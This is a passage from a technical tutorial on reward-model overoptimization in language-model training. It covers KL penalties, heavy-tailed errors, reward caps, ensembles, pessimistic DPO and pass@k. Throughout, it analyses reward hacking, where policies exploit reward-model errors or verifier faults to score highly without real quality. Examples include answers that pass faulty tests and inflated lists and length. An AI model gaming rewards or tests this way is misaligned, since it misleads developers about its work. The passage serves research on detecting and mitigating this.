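KL-regularized training has a similar effect. Its optimum multiplies the base policy by $e^{\lambda r}$, with $\lambda=1/\gamma$. This factor splits into $e^{\lambda q}e^{\lambda e}$, and multiplying a normal distribution by such an exponential raises its mean by $\lambda$ times its variance. Mean quality therefore rises by $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$, and the gap between proxy reward and quality is

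$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(e).$$

Halving the KL coefficient doubles both the gap and the improvement in quality. With errors like these, optimizing harder keeps improving the outputs, but they fall further short of what the developer expected.

### How risk seeking pays for errors

Reward errors that average zero over a policy's outputs don't affect that policy's rank under a risk-neutral objective. Under a risk-seeking objective, spread in the scores raises a policy's value, even when the spread comes from errors. If the errors are normal, exponential utility with a positive $\beta$ adds a bonus of $\tfrac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$, as exponential weights did for noisy labels.

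The same happens with max@k. Suppose that two policies produce outputs whose quality has variance 1. The first policy's outputs have a mean quality of 0, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The second policy's outputs have a mean quality of −0.5, and their scores have errors with variance 1. The second policy has the higher max@8, 1.51 compared with 1.42. But if someone draws eight outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, its true quality averages 1.42 under the first policy and only 0.51 under the second. Expected reward would have ranked the policies correctly.

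Rare large errors are worse. Suppose a random 1% of outputs have reward errors with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Exponential utility weights each output by $e^{\beta r}$. At $\beta=0.25$, this 1% of outputs gets 18% of the total weight, and at $\beta=0.5$ it gets more than 99.9%. Only 15% of 16-sample groups contain any of these outputs, so the effect will be intermittent in practice.

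A negative $\beta$ also magnifies reward errors, because it gives the most weight to outputs whose scores are far too low. But mistakenly avoiding a few good outputs is usually less harmful than seeking bad ones, because the policy can often produce another output that is just as good.

### When true quality falls

Stronger optimization sometimes makes outputs worse, which independent normal errors can't explain. One explanation is that the reward model makes larger errors on worse outputs.

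For example, suppose that half of the base policy's outputs are conventional, with a mean quality of 0 and an error standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are strange, with a mean quality of −3 and an error standard deviation of 2. Quality has variance 1 within each half. The optimal policies at different strengths are:

| λ = 1/γ | Strange outputs | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
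| 0 | 50% | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.43 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 3.00 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 82% | 6.18 | −0.45 |

Mild optimization removes strange outputs because they score poorly on average. Stronger optimization brings them back because the highest scores belong to them. (Quality recovers at still larger $\lambda$, but only because this simple model always contains better strange outputs to find.)

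Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

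Later work found similar curves without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to win rates for DPO and related methods. The formula fit better than a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treats overoptimization as a persistent problem in reinforcement learning, DPO and selection at deployment.

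Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The proof covers a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed. In that setting, the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL, because comparisons provide information about the very best outputs slowly.

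The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy was used for best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and its highest gold score was recorded. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, versus 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels, and when exponential reweighting of the samples replaced best-of-N.

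These experiments selected from fixed samples and didn't train a policy. Finding the peak also required gold scores, so a developer would need a trusted evaluation, such as human judgments, to know when to stop.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that its distribution under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then, for any target $m$ and any $\epsilon>0$, some policy has a mean proxy reward above $m$ and a KL divergence from the base policy below $\epsilon$.

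The proof constructs this policy. Pick a high score $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. Those outputs contribute at least $c$ to the mean reward, while the KL is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac1{P_0(r>t)},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under the base policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. If $P_0(r>t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$, the KL is about 0.15 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. For a standard normal reward, raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 to 1% would cost a KL of about 5,000.

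If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the base must have nearly the same mean quality. The high proxy reward then comes from error alone. The paper calls this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Increasing the KL coefficient doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the best achievable value of the KL-regularized objective, $\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}e^{r/\gamma}$, is infinite at every $\gamma$. Limiting the KL to a fixed budget doesn't help either, because the policy can make its rare exploits more extreme without making them more frequent.

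The problem can also arise without KL, when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error tail is instead thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs keeps rising.

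The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Other high-scoring policies may have better true quality, and which one training reaches depends on the optimizer. In addition, a real model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so its rewards are bounded, and a heavy-tailed distribution can only approximate them over the range of scores it can reach.

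### Tails of real reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, and so did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a sensible base policy would not generate random tokens.

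Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence was so unlikely under Llama that writing it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, requires only a small KL divergence.

These results make catastrophic failure less likely for those two models. However, they date from 2024 and measure the tail of the reward, not of the error directly, and a stronger search might find higher scores. They also don't explain overoptimization, since independent errors with light tails shouldn't cause it. The paper suggests that errors and quality are dependent, as in the example with strange outputs.

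### What caps and concave transforms can fix

Bounding each output's reward before averaging rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no output can contribute more than the bound. Applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead would make the problem worse, because extra reward would soon add almost nothing to the objective and the policy could satisfy it with a few extreme exploits and almost no KL divergence.

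The earlier example, where 1% of outputs had an error standard deviation of 10, shows where a cap should go. The expected quality of outputs at each score is:

| Proxy reward | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true quality | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

A score of 4 is good evidence of quality, but a score of 8 is almost certainly a mistake, so capping the reward near 4 keeps training from reinforcing the 8 more than the 4. At a KL of 1, training on the raw reward gives a mean quality of 0.25, and capping the reward at 4 raises it to 0.89. Without large errors, mean quality would be 1.

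The ideal utility here is the expected quality given the score, $\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]$, which is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment applied to scores. In the normal case it equals $r/2$, so every policy that reweights outputs by score alone has a mean quality equal to half its mean proxy reward. At any given KL, the raw reward gives the highest mean proxy reward, so a concave transform can only reduce true quality in this case. A concave transform helps when high scores are less trustworthy than moderate ones, which is consistent with the log-sigmoid experiments described earlier.

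Caps also leave errors in the middle of the range almost untouched. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to any answer containing a list. If an answer scores −0.5 when it deserves −1, a cap at 4 doesn't change its score. Log-sigmoid shrinks the 0.5 advantage only to 0.34, and it shrinks real differences in the same range just as much. A transform also can't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones, because that requires an estimate of the uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

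Bounding rewards can introduce its own error when extreme outcomes are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its rewards, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Best-of-N with an inaccurate reward model

Caps and other increasing transforms don't change which output best-of-N returns, except through ties, so the main protection there is a smaller $N$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how to choose it. They measure the reward model's error by its root-mean-square value $\varepsilon$ over the base policy's outputs. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by roughly

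$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The constant $C$ is larger when the base policy rarely produces the outputs that the comparison policy produces often. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term because the samples are more likely to include a good output. It also increases the second term, because selection can concentrate on the outputs with the largest errors.

For best-of-$N$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this second effect. The average size of the error on selected outputs is at most $\varepsilon N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, which for $\varepsilon=0.05$ is 0.08 when $N=4$ and 0.28 when $N=64$. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems the shortfall grows at about this rate.

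With the best $N$, the guaranteed shortfall scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues improve this to $\varepsilon$, which is the best possible rate, by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\max\big(0,\;r(y)-c\big),$$

where $c$ is a cutoff that depends on the prompt and the strength of the penalty. Above the cutoff, this is the optimum for KL-regularized training with $\gamma=1$ and the concave utility $\log(r-c)$. An output 10 units above the cutoff gets ten times the weight of one that is 1 unit above. Under the raw reward with $\gamma=1$, it would get about 8,100 times the weight.

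They tested both methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base policy:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

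The choice of reward model mattered much more than the method. Heavy selection with the weakest reward model made answers worse than not selecting at all. The comparison favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its penalty but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller $N$ would probably have avoided the loss with OASST.

### Verifier faults under pass@k

With a verifier, the important errors are wrong answers that pass. Suppose that a policy can't solve some prompt, but one output in a thousand exploits a fault in the tests. To the training algorithm, this prompt looks like a very hard one with a success rate of $f=0.001$. Its weight under pass@k is

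$$k(1-f)^{k-1}\approx k.$$

For $k=8$ the weight is 7.9, so the first gradient steps towards the exploit are about eight times as large as in ordinary training. Since many optimizers cancel a factor common to all prompts, the weight relative to other prompts matters more:

| Objective | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 4 |
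| GRPO, large groups | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| Pass@8 | 7.9 | 0.06 | 127 |
| Average log success rate | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

Policies should therefore learn to exploit such faults faster under pass@k than under expected reward, and faster still under objectives based on the log success rate. This is an inference from the prompt weights, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the policy samples the exploit often enough to learn from it.

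Low success rates also make a pass less trustworthy. If the verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, one in a thousand accepted answers is wrong on a prompt that the policy truly solves half the time. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 9% on a prompt it solves 1% of the time, and to half on a prompt it solves 0.1% of the time. Pass@k gives the most weight to prompts with low success rates, where a pass is least reliable.

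The weight falls as the exploit becomes more common, and under pass@8 it drops below 1 once more than 26% of attempts pass by using the exploit. By then, if the exploit also works on other prompts, shared parameters may have spread it to problems that the policy was already solving without it.

A developer can check for this with little work by reviewing each answer that was the only one in its group to pass. These answers earn the most credit under pass@k, and there are usually few enough of them to run extra tests or have a person read a sample. If many are wrong, the developer should fix the verifier or remove those prompts before raising $k$.

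## Allowing for uncertainty in the reward model

Extra tests can expose a faulty verifier, but no test shows how good an essay or a piece of advice is. For such outputs, a developer can train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to the same response. A developer can use this spread to be cautious about an output's true quality, which is different from being cautious about how much a policy's outputs vary.

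### Varied outputs and uncertain scores

Suppose ten reward models score two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt (these are not the A and B of earlier sections). Eight models score A at 2, and the other two score it at −4. All ten score B at 0. The mean score is 0.8 for A and 0 for B, so training on the mean favors A.

A policy that always writes A has a mean score of 0.8. So does a policy whose outputs the ten models agree about, scoring 80% of them at 2 and the rest at −4. Under the second policy, one user in five gets a bad answer, and training can make those answers rarer because their scores identify them. Under the first policy, all users get the same answer, which may be good or bad. Collecting more human comparisons could help determine which, but drawing more samples won't.

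The order of averaging and transforming matters here, as it does for the random judge scores in the section on testing a transform. If the trainer averages the ten scores first, no increasing transform can put B above A. If the trainer instead applies log-sigmoid to each model's score and then averages, A gets −0.91 and B gets −0.69, so B ranks first.

Transforming each reward model's score makes the objective averse to both disagreement among the models about an output and variation between outputs. To control these separately, the trainer can first reduce each output's ten scores to a certainty equivalent, then choose a transform for the variation between outputs.

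### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for a group of reward models, called an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. The entropic certainty equivalent from the section on exponential utility also works here, with the average taken over reward models instead of outputs. Every rule below values B at 0:

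| Rule | Value of A | Preferred output |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | A |
| Mean | 0.8 | A |
| Certainty equivalent, β = −0.2 | 0.09 | A |
| Mean of the worst half | −0.4 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −1.6 | B |
| Certainty equivalent, β = −1 | −2.40 | B |
| Minimum | −4 | B |

Under the certainty equivalent, the preference switches at $\beta\approx-0.22$. The median is more favourable to A than the mean because it does not depend on how low the two low scores are. Using the median protects against a few reward models scoring an output too high, but not against a majority doing so.

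For Bradley–Terry rewards, these rules need a common zero point, because all of a reward model's scores on a prompt can be shifted by a constant that differs between models. If one model's scores are 10 points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Subtracting each model's median score over base-policy outputs would also work.

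### One formula with two signs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how these rules are related. Let $p$ be the distribution of an output's possible rewards, such as the ten scores with equal weight. They replace the usual reward in the KL-regularized objective with

$$\tilde r=\pm\gamma\,\log\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\pm r/\gamma}.$$

The plus sign gives an optimistic reward and the minus sign gives a pessimistic one. These are entropic certainty equivalents with $\beta=1/\gamma$ and $\beta=-1/\gamma$, respectively. At $\gamma=1$, A is worth 1.78 under the optimistic formula and −2.40 under the pessimistic one.

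The pessimistic formula therefore approaches the mean as $\gamma$ grows and the minimum as $\gamma$ approaches zero. When $p$ is normal, it is exactly the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\gamma)$.

Training on a single reward model $m$ would multiply an output's base probability by $e^{r_m/\gamma}$, up to normalization. The optimistic formula uses the arithmetic mean of the ten models' multipliers, the pessimistic formula uses their harmonic mean, and training on the mean score uses their geometric mean. For A at $\gamma=1$, eight multipliers are 7.39 and two are 0.018, so the arithmetic mean is 5.91, the harmonic mean is 0.09 and the geometric mean is 2.23. B's multiplier is 1.

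The variance rule can be very inaccurate when the scores aren't normally distributed. The variance of A's scores is 5.76, so at $\beta=-2$ the rule gives A a value of $0.8-5.76=-4.96$, although no model scored it below −4. The exact certainty equivalent is −3.20, so the rule's value is too low. At $\beta=-1$ the rule's value is too high, at −2.08 compared with the exact −2.40.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. A simple safeguard is to use the lowest score as a floor for the result.

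Small ensembles can also miss the problem completely. If 20% of possible reward models would give A a low score, a random group of five contains none of them 33% of the time.

The formula ties the size of the penalty to the KL coefficient, but this default needs testing. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their main runs, which would give a default of $\lambda=50$. But they found that $\lambda=0.5$ worked best for best-of-N, and used $\lambda=0.1$ in one of their PPO experiments. Hahami and colleagues report no training experiments and acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be linked. A developer should therefore tune the degree of pessimism separately from $\gamma$.

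### Why Bayesian averaging gives the optimistic version

The optimistic formula comes from treating training as Bayesian inference. This approach shifts the rewards so that the highest possible reward is 0, and assumes that an output with reward $r$ succeeds with probability $e^{r/\gamma}$. The target policy is the base policy conditioned on success. When the reward is uncertain, the probability of success is the average $\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{r/\gamma}$, and Bayes' rule multiplies the output's base probability by this average. Because the exponential is convex, uncertainty raises the average.

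In the example with $\gamma=1$, subtracting 2 from every score makes the highest score 0. A is then certain to succeed if the eight favourable models are right, and almost certain to fail if the other two are right. Its overall chance of success is therefore about 80%, while B's is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, so it is correct to favour A in this case.

The optimism comes from the assumption about success, not from Bayes' rule. A developer who trusts $p$ and wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty should use the mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. A Bayesian approach can therefore justify the mean or the optimistic formula, depending on the goal, but another argument is needed to justify pessimism.

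For the pessimistic formula, Hahami and colleagues use the adversary described earlier for negative $\beta$, but it now makes low scores more likely, where before it made bad outputs more likely. At $\gamma=1$, it raises the probability that A is worth −4 from 20% to 99%. Assuming such an adversary makes sense if $p$ is unreliable. The optimizer's curse is a reason to expect this, because score distributions that were accurate for ordinary outputs may be too favourable for the ones that training selects. Pessimism can also be reasonable when $p$ is accurate, if bad answers are especially harmful.

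Neither argument applies to choosing which outputs people should label next. Favouring outputs that might be very good helps there, because labelling them will correct the mistake if they aren't. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, cites work that uses this uncertainty as an exploration bonus.

The adversary above changes each output's reward separately, which can be too cautious. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an adversary that instead picks one reward model from a set of plausible ones, and the policy maximizes its average reward under that model. Suppose one plausible model scores C at 2 and D at −1, and another does the reverse. The lowest score for each output is −1, so a refusal that both models score at 0 looks better than either. But a policy that writes C and D equally often averages 0.5 under both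 models. Although its outputs vary, its average quality is not uncertain, so a developer who cares only about that average should prefer it to refusing.

### What early ensembles could and couldn't fix

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in the setup introduced by Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, differing only in their random seeds, and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

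In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no decline in gold score at high $N$. The mean did decline when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules beat the average single model, by about 30% without label noise and up to 75% with it. (These percentages depend on where the gold score has its zero.)

With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough with these rules, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Under noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on their mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy to outputs on which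 the models agreed.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, but two built on different pretrained models chose different outputs from a set of 16 more than half the time.

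Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-N summarization with the largest reward models, the win rate over the starting model was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

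The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. One likely reason is that averaging already reduces independent errors, so pessimism can only help with the errors that remain. The mean of five independent errors has a fifth of the variance of one.

All the reward models shared some of those errors. After training with a pretraining ensemble, about half of the helpfulness answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers. If every reward model overrates lists by the same amount, their scores have no spread, and every rule in the table returns the same inflated value. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training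 data because their members all extrapolate in the same way.

Human preferences may systematically favour lists or length, but the random label errors in Coste and colleagues' experiment didn't. That could partly explain why their results were more encouraging. An ensemble can reduce mistakes that vary between reward models, but developers still have to look for mistakes the models share, for example by tracking the length and formatting of responses during training.

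### Reward models that output a distribution

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Bayesian methods keep a distribution over some of the model's parameters, often only those in its last layer, which gives each output a distribution of possible rewards. Other models predict a mean and a variance, but that variance usually represents noise in the labels, not a lack of training data.

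*RewardUQ* compared several ensemble and Bayesian methods on accuracy and how well their stated confidence matched their results. The language model's size and initialization made the most difference. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models and would probably have done better with models already tuned for scoring. The comparison didn't include policy training, so it doesn't show which uncertainty estimates best prevent overoptimization.

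Best-of-N can also use the estimated uncertainty of each output's reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. Unlike an increasing transform, this can change which candidate is selected, because a candidate with a slightly lower score but much less uncertainty can have a higher bound.

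*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) bases the uncertainty on how many times an output has been compared with others. An output that won 3 of 4 comparisons has the same win rate as one that won 300 of 400, but its true win rate is far less certain. The paper represents the true win rate with a Beta distribution, which is commonly used for unknown probabilities. With a uniform prior, the distribution's standard deviation is 0.18 after 4 comparisons and 0.02 after 400. The paper uses this distribution to train a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance, then trains a policy on the CVaR of its returns.

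In a simulated robot task, the worst 10% of episodes had an average return of −2,215 with this method, compared with −3,092 with ordinary preference-based training. The overall average was slightly lower, at −1,896 compared with −1,815. However, the experiment does not separate the two kinds of caution. The risky region had few comparisons, but it also added random noise to the robot's movements during both data collection and testing, so avoiding it would help even if its rewards were known exactly.

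Xu and colleagues' language-model test avoids this problem because the chosen token fully determines how the text changes. They fine-tuned models with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters on safety preferences, and GPT-4o judged the responses to 280 prompts. The method led to fewer harmful outputs than ordinary training. They attribute this to harmful text being rare in the data and therefore uncertain. The method might also suppress excellent answers that are rare, so developers should check for this.

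### Pessimistic DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also be wrong. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose a pessimistic version of DPO called PEPO. They split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each, using small adapters on a shared model. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction that gives their implicit rewards a common zero point.

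For example, suppose two policies give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Ignoring the correction, the lowest probabilities for the three answers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which normalize to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The middle answer becomes the most likely, although neither policy ranks it first, because both give it a reasonably high probability.

Normalizing over all possible texts would be impossible, so PEPO can use rejection sampling. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, half of the draws are accepted. PEPO rejects more draws when the policies disagree more. A faster approximation combines the probabilities token by token.

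Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough data, PEPO can perform nearly as well as any policy whose usual responses the data cover well. DPO's corresponding guarantee requires the data to cover every policy's responses, including bad ones. But the proof for PEPO treats each prompt and response as a separate case, and the data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For text, that number is so large that the theorem explains the method's logic but doesn't guarantee its performance.

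They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many different models, and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | PEPO, token by token | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χ²PO replaces DPO's KL penalty with one related to the chi-squared penalty described earlier. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the table doesn't show how hard it would be to choose when to stop. The full training curves do show this. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with two or three policies. On Mistral-7B and a similar model, using more policies made the results worse because each had less data.

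These comparisons are between an ensemble and single models, so part of the gain could come from combining several policies rather than from pessimism. PEPO also slows generation and doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

### When people disagree

The ten scores for A could also have come from ten people. Perhaps A is a sarcastic joke that eight of them enjoy and two find hurtful, while B is a plain answer that nobody minds. The certainty equivalent at $\beta=-1$ is still −2.40, but the scores now vary because people's preferences differ. If reward models give different estimates of a fixed quantity, at least some are wrong, and more data could show which. Asking a thousand more people might only confirm the split, because all ten can be right about what they prefer.

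*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, distinguishes mistakes in labelling from cases with no single correct preference. For example, one reader may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. In such cases, it is best to find out who is asking. Giving A to the eight who like it and B to the other two would earn an average reward of 1.6, compared with 0.8 for always giving A and 0 for always giving B. No amount of pessimism about a shared reward can achieve this. Liu and colleagues describe personalized reward models, which fit different rewards to individual annotators or groups.

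If everyone must get the same answer, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the people who like it least. This is a judgement about fairness between people that better statistics can't settle. A negative $\beta$ gives those people extra weight, which may be right for serious harms but could make jokes and opinions bland.

Ordinary reward models can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose people prefer one output to another 60% of the time. They might all be nearly indifferent, or 60% might strongly prefer the first and 40% the second. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is 0.41 in both cases. With enough data, every model in an ensemble would converge on that difference, leaving almost no spread between them.

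Coste and colleagues found that noisy labels increase the spread between reward models when data is limited. A pessimistic rule may then penalize an output simply because people disagree about it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures model uncertainty by the spread across an ensemble of value estimates, and measures disagreement separately by the spread of human ratings. But it uses both to lower an action's score, so it treats a controversial answer much like an unfamiliar one.

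To find out whether reward models disagree because they lack data or because people want different things, a developer can have several people rate the same outputs, then retrain the reward models with the extra data. If the models' scores move closer together, the spread came at least partly from a lack of data, and pessimism was a reasonable temporary measure. If the ratings remain divided, the language model needs more information about its users, or the developer needs an explicit policy for serving people who want different things.

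## Measuring the effect on diversity and tails

Two training runs can reach the same average reward even though one produces uniformly decent answers and the other produces a mix of excellent answers and failures. To measure a transform's effect, a developer needs many scored samples per prompt from the base policy, a run trained on the untransformed reward, and a run trained on the transformed reward. All three should use the same prompts, sampling temperature and number of samples.

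### The best and worst rewards

Useful statistics to record for each prompt are the median reward, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the averages of the lowest and highest 1%. Estimating the extremes requires many samples. With 64 samples, there is a 53% chance that none comes from the worst 1% of the policy's outputs, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 samples.

Small samples also make the worst outputs look better than they are. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst quarter of all outputs averages 0.125, but the lowest of four samples averages 0.2 and the lowest four of 16 average 0.147. These averages are therefore only comparable between two models at the same sample size.

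Variation between prompts has to be measured separately, by subtracting the base policy's mean reward on each prompt from the trained policy's mean. This also cancels the arbitrary offset in the rewards. Training may have made responses worse on the prompts with the lowest differences. However, if rewards on a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, and each policy is sampled 16 times, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7. Some prompts will therefore look harmed by chance, so it is worth sampling the worst ones again.

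### Pass@k and lucky guesses

Plotting pass@k for many values of $k$ shows whether a model became more reliable, covered more problems, or gained one at the expense of the other. For a problem with success rate $p$, Walder and Karkhanis show that the pass@k estimate from $n$ samples has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{k^2\,p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}{n}$$

when $n$ is large. At $p=0.1$ and $k=8$, 256 samples give an estimate of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.07. Averaging over 30 such problems reduces the error to 0.013. But if pass@8 differs between problems with a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice of those 30 problems adds an error of about 0.07. More problems then help more than more samples.

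Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. It also counts lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. At large $k$, evaluators should either read the reasoning behind rare successes or use tests that are hard to pass by luck.

### Entropy, answers and methods

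Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are:

$$H(\pi\mid x)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Trainers usually record entropy per token because this takes little compute. Entropy counts rewording as diversity. A policy that writes one solution in eight equally likely wordings has an entropy of $\log 8\approx2.08$, and so does a policy that uses eight different methods equally often.

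Because the text determines the final answer, entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{text})=H(\text{answer})+H(\text{text}\mid\text{answer}).$$

In both of these examples the policy always reaches the same answer, so all the entropy is in the second part. Answer entropy therefore can't distinguish new methods from new wordings. It can also decrease for a good reason, such as the policy no longer giving nine different wrong answers.

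Counts of distinct answers have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,024 solutions per problem and found more unique final answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO, which they interpret as more diverse reasoning. But a competition problem has only one correct answer, so a higher count doesn't show that the model found more ways to solve the problem.

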